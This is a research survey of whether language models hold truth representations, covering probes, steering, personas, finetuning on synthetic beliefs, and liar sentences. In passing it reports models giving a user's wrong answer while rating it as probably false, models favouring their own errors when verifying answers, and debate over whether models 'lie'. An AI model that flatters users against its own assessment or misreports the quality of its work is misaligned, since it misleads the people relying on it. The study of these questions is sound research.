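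If the measure is sound, the trained model shows no sign of internally rejecting the fact. But putting a new fact in the field changes what the model appears to hold true without changing its weights. The model also gave up its facts under user pushback more often than models finetuned on a single fact did. An internal measure of disbelief can therefore be low even when the model has adopted a viewpoint only for the current prompt.

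### Playing a historical character

Prompting gave the opposite result in role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* covers 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in several ways. The falsehoods a persona would have believed and those it would have rejected are all labelled "false", so the two groups differ only in the persona's view of them.

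Prompting made the model play its characters convincingly but hardly changed what the truth probe detected. Falsehoods that a character believed scored somewhat higher than those it rejected, but did not reach the range of true statements. Finetuning on 300 answers in character had almost as little effect. The researchers compared this with two deeper kinds of training. One, Open Character Training, teaches a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions in character. The other produces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways.

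The table gives the rise in the probe's score for false statements, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The other columns show how often the model stood by a false statement when challenged and how often it used the statement in later reasoning. The probe figure for emergent misalignment is for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

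| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by it | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary finetuning, the model spoke as Darwin but mostly abandoned his mistaken claims when challenged, often while staying in character. The probe's low scores are consistent with this, which suggests that the probe detects something more stable than the current role. The scores also predicted which statements the model would stand by. It stood by about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

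The two deeper methods are closer than the table suggests. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.124 as the figure for Open Character Training at layer 30 and 0.201 as the figure at layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment.

Deep training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original direction and the one found after training was 0.82 for ordinary persona finetuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each finetuned model on labelled everyday facts. This assumes that the model still holds those facts true, which is Davidson's principle of charity again. If finetuning had also upset the model's everyday beliefs, the new probe would be misleading. For emergent misalignment, at least, the original probe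 gave a rise equal to or larger than the new probe's.

Differences between the prompts may explain why one reversed the probe's classifications of statements about cakes while another barely affected those about the aether. Slocum and colleagues tried 20 prompts for each fact and kept the one that persuaded the model best. A prompt that asks for Darwin only asks the model to play someone, and the model probably represents Darwin as wrong about some things. The two experiments also put the statements in different parts of the conversation, but the role-play researchers tried the other arrangement and got similar results. So truth probes seem to respond more to what a prompt presents as true than to what a character in it would say.

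Giving a model a persona may be enough to change a truth probe's scores on disputed questions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared the scores for controversial statements when eight models took on liberal or conservative personas. All but one of the significant differences were in the expected direction. Such statements often have no agreed labels, so the extensional criterion can't determine which persona's scores are closer to the truth.

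### Four models and four incompatible worlds

One experiment needed no judgement about which claims were true. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, wrote four sets of synthetic documents from the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI assistants, and finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. Each set gave a different account of what most users want: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate goals, or just to finish the task.

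They used Bürger and colleagues' method to find a truth direction in the original model, from statements about cities and Spanish translations and the negations of those statements. They then applied the direction unchanged to the four finetuned models. In each model's activations, the claims from its own documents lay further towards "true" than the competing claims.

At most one of the four accounts of what most users want can be right. If the direction tracked what is true in the world, it would rank the claims in the same order in all four models. The ranking depended on what each model had read, so the direction can't be tracking the facts about users, but it fits a representation of what the model holds true. Unlike the models that played Darwin, these models had no character in the prompt whose viewpoint could explain the scores.

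Familiarity is still a possible explanation, because each model had seen thousands of sentences like its own claims. Kumar and colleagues partly tested this by negating the claims, and the effect persisted. A feature that responds only to familiar words would score a claim and its negation about equally, since they share nearly all their words. But a feature that tracks how likely a text is could still pass this test, because the negated claim is unlikely after that training.

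The models' behaviour provides some support independent of the probe. In a game where the model could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it, the models trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They had apparently formed expectations about people in particular. But when they had no record of the partner, they sent more than the original model did, even though they scored lower on a questionnaire about trust. Judging what they hold true by their answers would therefore lead to a different conclusion than judging it by their choices.

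### A wrong answer that the model repeats

A probe's score can change without training the model. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied and the model answered again.

If the probe detected what is true in the world, its score should rise when a right answer replaces a wrong one, fall in the reverse case, and stay the same when the model repeats a wrong answer. The score rose by 0.64 on average when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. It fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. But it also rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the model stayed wrong.

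Part of that last rise comes from how Tran fitted the probe. He trained it on the same first answers, so it gave the wrong ones scores close to 0, and almost any change in the activations would raise those scores. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, the rise was 0.32, so most of it remained. He found a smaller rise of 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but the effect didn't replicate in four other models.

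Tran concludes that in Qwen2.5-7B the probe's score correlates with whether the model keeps its answer, not with whether the answer is true. This explains the repeated errors, but not why the score also rose when the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The probe may detect a mixture of correctness and how settled the model is on its answer. Asking the same question again provides no new evidence, so it should not change either a feature that represents what is true in the world or a stable belief. These analyses were exploratory, and both of Tran's preregistered hypotheses failed.

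The conversation also changed other signs of belief in different ways. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, its estimate that its current answer was true fell by about 0.85, so it gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false. A researcher who took the answer as a sign of acceptance would reach a different conclusion from one who asked the model whether the answer was true.

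### Belief, supposition and coherence with the context

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how earlier sentences in a text affect a probe's output for a later one. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there support the answer "December" and contradict "June". The researchers marked the premises as correct or incorrect, or left them out.

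These are the average probabilities from a probe on Llama2-7b that they had trained with labels on questions without premises:

| Premises | Answer the premises support | Answer the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marked correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Marked incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

If a model relies on the text, it should treat a premise marked incorrect as false, and the premise should no longer support "December". Both markings should give 0.78 if the model relies on its own knowledge instead, because New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the marking. The result was in between, but closer to what we would expect from a model that relies on the text. In later layers, an instruction-trained version of another model, OLMo-7B, relied on the text more than the version without that training.

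A probe that follows premises could be detecting one of several things:

- **Belief.** The model has learned something from the premise, as a person learns from a reliable friend. The change should last after the text moves on.
- **Supposition.** The model works out what would be true if the premise were. The change should disappear once the text withdraws the premise.
- **Coherence.** The later sentence fits well with the earlier ones. The change should depend on how well the sentences go together, even if neither supports the other.

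Schouten and colleagues didn't withdraw premises, so their results can't separate belief from supposition. Some of their data do show that the probes don't simply read a record of what is true in the world. They gave the models descriptions of pictures, such as children playing in water, and asked whether the children were wet. The models had no other information about these children, yet the probes trained with labels responded to the descriptions.

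The probes also responded to premises that should have made no difference. For the probe in the table, an unrelated premise changed the probability by about 90% as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters changed it as much as a real premise. Training the probe on questions with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters and reduced the effect of unrelated premises. Coherence may explain part of this, but random characters don't cohere with anything, so some of the change probably comes from the mere presence of extra text in the prompt.

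The researchers then changed activations in Llama2-13b instead of the text, moving those of premises marked correct towards "false" along the probe's direction. Statements that the premises supported became up to about ten percentage points less probable, and statements that they contradicted became more probable. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it evaluates what follows. It would do so whether that position represented a belief or a supposition.

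The negation rule can't separate them either. Whatever the premise Q, the probabilities of a statement H and its negation given Q should add up to 1, so the rule holds inside every supposition. But the laws of probability also connect the suppositions to one another:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(H \mid \text{not } Q)\,P(\text{not } Q)$$

Suppose a model gives Q a probability of 0.9, H a probability of 0.8 if Q is true, and H a probability of 0.3 if Q is false. It should then give H a probability of 0.75 when the text doesn't mention Q. Whatever probability it gives Q, its probability for H should lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A researcher can check this without labels, and the check tests whether the probabilities a model gives in different contexts could all come from one set of beliefs.

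In the table, the probability without premises is 0.50, outside the range from 0.59 to 0.78. This doesn't prove that the probe breaks the rule, because the figures are averages and many questions had several premises, which the researchers marked incorrect all at once. Even a model with stable beliefs could produce this pattern if it doesn't retrieve the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere until the text mentions it, even in a denial.

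## Whether the model uses the representation

When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activations along a probe's truth direction, the model changed its estimate of whether the statements that followed were true. Most probing experiments only read the activations, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe picks up.

### Winning positions and playing to win

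Philosophers have often compared language with chess (Pickel and Rabern 2022), and Michael Dummett's "Truth" (1959) builds an argument on the comparison. Someone who has learned how the pieces move and has a complete list of final positions, sorted into "won" and "lost", can classify any final position correctly. But she could not learn from the list that players try to reach the positions marked "won", because the list would be just as accurate for a game in which everyone tries to lose. Dummett held that playing to win is part of the concept of winning. He thought that aiming to make true statements is likewise part of the concept of truth, and that sorting sentences into true and false leaves this out.

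The list of won positions corresponds to an extension. The T-schema doesn't supply the missing part either, because it gives only the condition under which each sentence is true, not what anyone does with the true ones.

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, each of them 2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one, and the later layers read only the second entry. Here is how two probes would do on the four statements about Paris and Riga:

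| Probe | Correct verdicts | The model's answers if someone reverses the entry the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 0) | 4 of 4 | unchanged |
| w = (0, 1) | 4 of 4 | all reversed |

Both probes satisfy both criteria, but the model acts only on the entry that the second probe reads.

Dummett's point needs some adjustment before it applies to models. A parent who loses to a child on purpose is still playing chess, and a liar has to keep track of the truth as carefully as an honest person does. So a model can use a truth representation without aiming to say true things, as long as the representation affects its output the way a belief would.

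Whether the model uses the representation matters even to a researcher who only wants to know whether a proof is correct. A representation that the model ignores can still be accurate, but she can't check the probe on proofs that nobody can follow, so she needs some other reason to trust it there. If the model relies on the representation, mistakes in it lead to worse predictions, and training tends to correct them. Without that correction, there is less reason to expect the representation to stay accurate on new kinds of statement. Use also matters if she wants to detect lies, because she then needs to know what the model holds true, which is hard to separate from what it acts on.

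### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is right about settled facts that the model should know | extensional |
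| Coherence | It respects "not", "and" and "or", and treats paraphrases alike | disquotational |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | neither |
| Use | The model draws on it, as one draws on a belief, to work out its output | neither |

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs help explain why language models perform so well. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since whoever controls that text could fill it with falsehoods. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. They compare their standard to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter starts with beliefs about things like whether it is raining and leaves beliefs about monetary policy for later.

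Accuracy is narrower than the extensional criterion, because a mistake about an obscure fact doesn't count against the representation. The restriction also excludes the questions where we would most like to know what a model holds true, such as whether string theory is correct. Accuracy also can't rule out rivals such as "true and easy to verify online". Azaria and Mitchell used accuracy alone to select the classifier that failed on negated statements. Negating a set of common facts cut its accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

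Coherence covers more than the negation rule. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" must also work when "and" joins the two, in either order. It must give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence alone too weak, because "true in possible world w" is coherent for every choice of w. This is the same problem as that of the 2ⁿ valuations.

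Uniformity would let a researcher extend a probe from the subjects she has labels for to the ones she doesn't. If a model stored truth along one direction for cities and along its reverse for numbers, she would need to know this before she could interpret the probe's output for either. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the methods available. A model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would in some sense have beliefs, but it wouldn't have a single representation of them. However, a researcher can confirm uniformity only across subjects for which she already has labels.

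Use is the hardest standard to test, though it is easy to test for grammar. If someone changes a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". The effect of a belief, however, depends on other things, such as the believer's goals. A person who learns that a bridge has collapsed may take another road or send an enemy across it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we know too little about how a language model works overall to predict what it should do with a new belief.

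### Adding a direction to the activations

The usual test for use is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations and measures how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the rule

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w$$

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a is the strength. With a = 0.1, the push moves the activation by a tenth of its own length. For truthfulness, they make this change from the last token of the question onward and measure how likely the model then finds true and false answers.

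Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will damage it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) studies steering in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Responses with the lowest score for readable text were 30–35% accurate, while those with the highest score were 70–90% accurate. So if steering towards "false" makes a model answer more questions wrongly, the steering may just have disrupted it. Herrmann and Levinstein count a systematic fall in performance as evidence that the model uses the representation, but that evidence is weak without further controls. One control is to steer towards "true" as well, since damage seldom makes a model more accurate.

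Another control is to push the activation equally hard in a random direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/64, so a random push barely moves the activation along the truth direction. If it changes the answers as much as a push along the truth direction does, the size of the push explains the effect.

Pushes of equal length can still disrupt a model to different degrees. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same side effect on neutral text:

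$$K = \text{average over neutral sentences of } \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here p₀(v) is the probability of the next token v without the push, and p_T(v) is the probability with the push. K is 0 if the push changes nothing, and about 0.02 if it changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. K doesn't capture disruption that appears only on the task.

Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, made steering along truth directions well known. The method shifts a model's activations while it writes an answer, without changing its weights. It made answers more truthful, and later work on steering adopted the same basic approach.

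### All four standards at once

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the units within an attention block that each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use the representation. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes to other datasets. A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the statements are true, so that about 80% of the statements it scores 0.8 are true. Calibration matters because the scores of a statement and its negation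 have to add up to 1 only if they are probabilities.

An accurate probe can still fall short on coherence. Suppose a probe mostly follows Bürger and colleagues' general direction t_G but also slightly follows t_P, which tracks whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. Suppose also that t_G contributes 2 or −2 to the probe's score, and t_P contributes 0.5 or −0.5.

| Statement | Total | Score |
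|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Riga is in Estonia. | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Riga is not in Estonia. | 1.5 | 0.82 |

All four verdicts are right, but the two pairs of scores add up to about 1.1 and 0.9. Compound sentences could cause further trouble. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, so a layer that suits "Paris is in France" may be too early for a sentence with "and". Further experiments are needed to test whether either explanation holds for Mendozza and Søgaard's models.

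The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which, roughly, a state is a belief if it plays the causal role of one.

### The best probe and the best direction to push

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects truth is also the one that best changes the output. They considered a whole range of directions:

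$$w_\lambda \ \propto\ (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here Σ_W is the covariance matrix within each class. When λ is very large, the formula gives Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction. As λ shrinks, the direction tilts away from features that vary widely among statements with the same truth value.

In the earlier example of famous and obscure cities, truth shifted the activation along (1, 0) and fame shifted it along (3, 3). In the last column, we assume that the model uses only the first entry of the activation, so the effect of a push of fixed length is proportional to the push's cosine with (1, 0).

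| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Relative effect of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 | (2, −1) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 |

The same thing happened in real models. Sadeghi and Becker studied directions for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tried, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and steering worked better closer to the mass-mean end.

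A researcher who selects a direction for its accuracy, as the extensional criterion suggests, will therefore tend to miss the one that affects the model most. Steering doesn't identify exactly which direction the model uses either. For sentiment, a direction in the middle of the range had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mass-mean direction, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

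### What a successful push leaves open

Suppose that shifting a model's activations along some direction makes it answer "TRUE" to "Riga is in Estonia". The direction might represent truth, or it might only make the word "TRUE" more likely. A researcher could test this by asking the model which language the street signs in Riga are in. If the shift makes the model treat the statement as true, it should now tend to answer "Estonian", but there is no reason to expect that change if the direction only promotes the word "TRUE". A change in the answer about street signs is closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use than a change in a true-or-false verdict.

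Outperforming a random direction is also weak evidence that the model uses a direction. In the table above, the direction (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the one the model uses, while a random direction in a large model has a cosine of about 0.016. A direction that mixes truth with fame will therefore easily outperform a random one. The push may also take the activation outside its normal range. If the later layers respond only when an entry exceeds 5, and that entry is normally 2 or −2, adding 6 can change the answer even though the model never uses the entry in ordinary text.

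If shifting the representation doesn't change the model's output, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may keep a copy of the information at another token or recover it in a later layer.

The effect also depends on how consistently the model repeats its answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on trivia questions that the models had answered wrongly and never answered correctly in six attempts. Steering made a model 18–44 percentage points more likely to abstain when it rarely repeated its wrong answer, but only 2–5 points more likely when it repeated that answer in at least four of five further attempts. A researcher who tested only the second kind of question might have concluded that the models hardly use the direction.

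### Why a model would come to encode truth

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy transformer learned a truth direction because true statements appeared near other true ones. The researchers looked for the same tendency in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". The chance that two mentions from the same article both had this label was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if the labels were scattered at random. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as certainly false. The figures may therefore show only that denials cluster together.

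Each text in their toy data has four tokens, such as "Paris, France, Riga, Latvia". Both countries are right with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a network that can tell the two kinds of text apart improves its prediction of the last token by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit if half the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The main experiments used 99%, so a small incentive was enough to produce a truth direction.

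The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. For thousands of batches after that, it predicted the memorised answer for the second pair even when the first pair was false. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a false first pair. This timing is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone that the network uses the truth direction.

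Ravfogel and colleagues traced how a simplified version of the network does this. When the input is "Paris, France", the predicted country and the actual country largely cancel out in the activation. With "Paris, Spain" they don't, so the activation is longer. The network then divides each activation by its length. Suppose the stored fact that Riga is in Latvia contributes 1 to the activation, and a mismatch adds four more entries of size 1. After division, the stored fact has a strength of 1 following a true pair and 1/√5, or about 0.45, following a false one. The network therefore predicts Latvia for Riga with less confidence after a false statement about Paris.

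In Dummett's terms, the network can tell winning positions from losing ones, but it uses the distinction to predict the players' moves, whatever they are aiming for. After a false statement, the network's truth direction makes the right answer less likely. Similarly, when Llama-3-8B had to predict which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the mass-mean direction at one layer tended to raise that probability again. But this would also happen if the direction represented how reliable the text is, rather than whether a particular sentence is true.

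The theory also allows for a representation that follows what the training text usually says rather than the facts. In the toy data, the "true" country is the one that appears most often with the city. If most of the texts had put Riga in Estonia, the network would have learned to treat that as true and used it in the same way. Evidence of use can therefore show that a representation matters to the model, but it cannot rule out this possibility.

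A truth direction can arise even when training doesn't reward it. In the simplified network, one appeared when all the training texts were true, as a side effect of how the network had memorised facts. The direction disappeared when the researchers also trained the network's attention, because the network learned to ignore the first pair.

### One belief behind sixteen outputs

A researcher can also look for evidence of use in a model's behaviour, by checking whether a single belief explains many different things the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients might have chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, the researchers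 collected three probability estimates and 13 decisions.

They assume that one number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision j,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where α_j and β_j are constants fitted to the data. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

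Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of having the disease. It should accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because that bet is worth taking at any probability above 20%. If the gain were only two points, the model should refuse, because the probability would need to be above 33%. Smolin and Wilder posed the same choices as bets, as explicit probability thresholds, and as statements of how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

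The researchers inferred z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also stayed accurate for types of decision and areas left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. Many of them also needed more confidence to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the researchers examined for it. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

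In capable models, different behaviours mostly indicate the same degree of belief. In the best models, the answer to one request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs. This helps with a difficulty for the acceptance test, whose result depended on which behaviour counts as accepting a statement. But models may be worse at describing the reasons for their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models' choices between two options were predictable, but that the models had limited ability to say what drove them.

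The experiment doesn't test coherence between different statements, since each z concerns only one question. It also doesn't locate the belief inside the model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method can specify the behaviour whose internal cause researchers should then look for. A demanding test of whether the model uses a truth direction would be to push the model's activations along it and check that the stated probability, the bets and the other decisions change together, as they would if z changed.

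Such an experiment would also have to choose when to read the activations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probe applied to a bare statement, as most truth probes are, may therefore measure a belief that changes before the model acts.

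## Sentences that speak of truth, including liar sentences

Most of the statements in these experiments are about cities, reviews or sums, and don't contain the word "true". Statements that contain the word test disquotation more literally. By the T-schema, a model should treat "Riga is in Latvia" and "'Riga is in Latvia' is true" alike.

In the behavioural version of this test, a researcher asks the model a question and then asks whether its answer is true. In the internal version, she applies a probe to a statement and to sentences that call it true or false. If the plain statement scores 0.9, the others should score as follows:

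| Text | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia. | 0.9 |
| "Riga is in Latvia" is true. | 0.9 |
| "Riga is in Latvia" is false. | 0.1 |

### Does a model accept its own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. It used a generator prompt to get an answer from a model and a validator prompt to have the same model judge that answer.

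A model that calls every answer correct would pass the simplest form of this test. In some tasks, the model therefore had to give wrong answers as well as right ones, and then reject the ones it had meant to be wrong. In others, it had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results ranged from 52.0% on a task about conflicting instructions to 95.3% on factual questions.

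Those models are long out of date, and later work also made the test stricter. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's generator and validator scores across all candidate answers, including ones it would rarely give. For example, Gemma-2-2B readily continues "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Its two scores had a correlation of 0.76 for categories like these and 0.58 for synonyms, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for categories is partly due to right answers scoring higher than wrong ones on both measures. It was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone.

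A low generator score doesn't always mean that the model rejects an answer. Gemma-2-2B accepts that a poodle is a mammal but seldom continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", perhaps because "dog" is a more natural answer. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. Let v be the probability that an ideally rational agent gives to an answer being correct. Let g be its probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one, and g′ when asked for an incorrect one. Then

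$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{g}{g'}\cdot r$$

where r compares how readily the agent uses the answer when it thinks it wrong and has to give a wrong one with how readily it uses it when it thinks it right and has to give a right one. If only the answer's familiarity matters, r is 1. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas, and equally sure about oganesson:

| Answer | g | g′ | g/g′ |
|---|---|---|---|
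| Helium | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Oganesson | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 9 |

The agent is 500 times more likely to answer "helium", but by the ratio it is equally confident in both. Nobody can measure r for a real model, so the researchers assume it is close to 1. They tried this correction and a simpler one based on how likely the answer is as text in general. In models without the extra training, the correction they chose for each task gave correlations between 0.22 and 0.48 for following instructions, writing code and naming members of categories. Training for consistency raised the highest correlation to 0.76. In one model, the simpler correction lowered the correlation on code from 0.34 to 0.22.

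A model may endorse its own answers even when they are wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts 20% of comparable errors by other models, these ratios mean that it accepts about 37% to 68% of its own. Accepting its own errors improves a model's result on the behavioural test.

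### When the output and the probe disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares what models output about a statement's truth with what probes detect in their activations. Earlier work had found that the two sometimes disagree and that probes tend to be more accurate, and some researchers had concluded that models "lie".

Liu and colleagues divide the disagreements between outputs and probes into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. The probes often did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because more of their answers were both confident and correct. Suppose a model's output gives "Riga is in Estonia" a probability of 0.52 and a probe gives it 0.48. Their different verdicts are no evidence that the model is hiding a firm belief. In other cases, outputs and probes did better on different questions, and combining them improved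 accuracy.

This comparison is relevant to the acceptance test because it shows that a probe can disagree with the model's answers for reasons that have little to do with lying. It doesn't show how a probe would score the sentence "'Riga is in Latvia' is true".

### Why failing says more than passing

No published study appears to have run the internal version directly, by scoring p, "'p' is true" and "'p' is false" with the same probe. The logic of the test is simple. Suppose a feature F applies to exactly the true sentences, including those that contain the word "true". Then each of these claims holds if and only if the next one does:

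1. F applies to "'p' is true".
2. "p" is true.
3. p.
4. F applies to "p".

If F applies to only one of the two sentences, it must be wrong about one of them, and the researcher can see this without knowing whether p. But she can't tell why F is wrong. The model may mishandle the quotation marks, or the probe may depend on how the statement is worded. As an earlier section described, just asking a model whether a statement is correct changes the model's truth directions.

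Passing the test is weaker evidence. A model could pass by treating "is true" as an empty phrase like "indeed", since "Indeed, Riga is in Latvia" should also score the same as "Riga is in Latvia". A feature that detects any mention of Latvia would also give the first two sentences in the opening table the same score. The sentence with "is false" would rule out that feature, but not the rival predicate "an informed person would say so", because an informed person who says that Riga is in Latvia also denies that it is false.

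Unlike "indeed", "true" can apply to a sentence without quoting it. To evaluate "Kurt's last remark is true", a model has to find the remark and work out whether it is true, and can't just ignore the words "is true".

### Statements about other statements

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested sentences of this kind. One of his examples has three sentences:

- Sentence 1: Sentence 2 is true.
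- Sentence 2: Sentence 3 is false.
- Sentence 3: Sentence 1 is false and sentence 2 is true.

To find out whether sentence 1 is true, a reader has to evaluate sentence 2, then sentence 3, then sentence 1 again. But only one of the eight possible assignments of truth values is consistent, with sentences 1 and 2 true and sentence 3 false.

Bae used 56 circular systems that had exactly one solution. He made a second version of each by replacing the references that closed a loop with the constants TRUE or FALSE. The solution stayed the same, but a reader could now work it out step by step. In four open models, he then fitted truth directions to statements about sums and applied them at the end of questions such as "D is true".

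In the non-circular versions, the directions separated questions whose answer was "true" from those whose answer was "false" with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85. In the circular versions, the AUROCs were 0.44 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. So a direction found from sums carried over reasonably well to claims about the truth of other statements when those claims could be settled step by step.

The circular systems may have been too hard for the models to solve before they started writing. Bae also rewrote each system as a list of logical constraints that didn't mention truth, and the AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.60. The models correctly answered 72% of the questions without loops, 32% of the circular ones and 18% of the constraint versions.

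All the systems had a solution, but the models called the circular ones inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the versions without loops, and 36 points more often than the constraint versions. The effect was just as strong when Bae replaced true and false statements with switches that were on or off, so the word "true" didn't cause it. The models seem to treat an unresolved loop as a contradiction.

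### The liar sentence

Some loops really do have no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject traces the puzzle back to antiquity. In Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, an early version goes back to Epimenides of Crete, who reputedly said that all Cretans are always liars. The modern version needs only a name for a sentence. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Then:

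1. By the T-schema, "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true.
2. L is the sentence "L is not true".
3. So L is true if and only if L is not true.

Line 3 is a contradiction whether or not L is true. Banning phrases like "this sentence" wouldn't help, because L refers to itself by name. Even arithmetic can express such sentences, because logicians can number a language's sentences and construct one equivalent to a claim about its own number.

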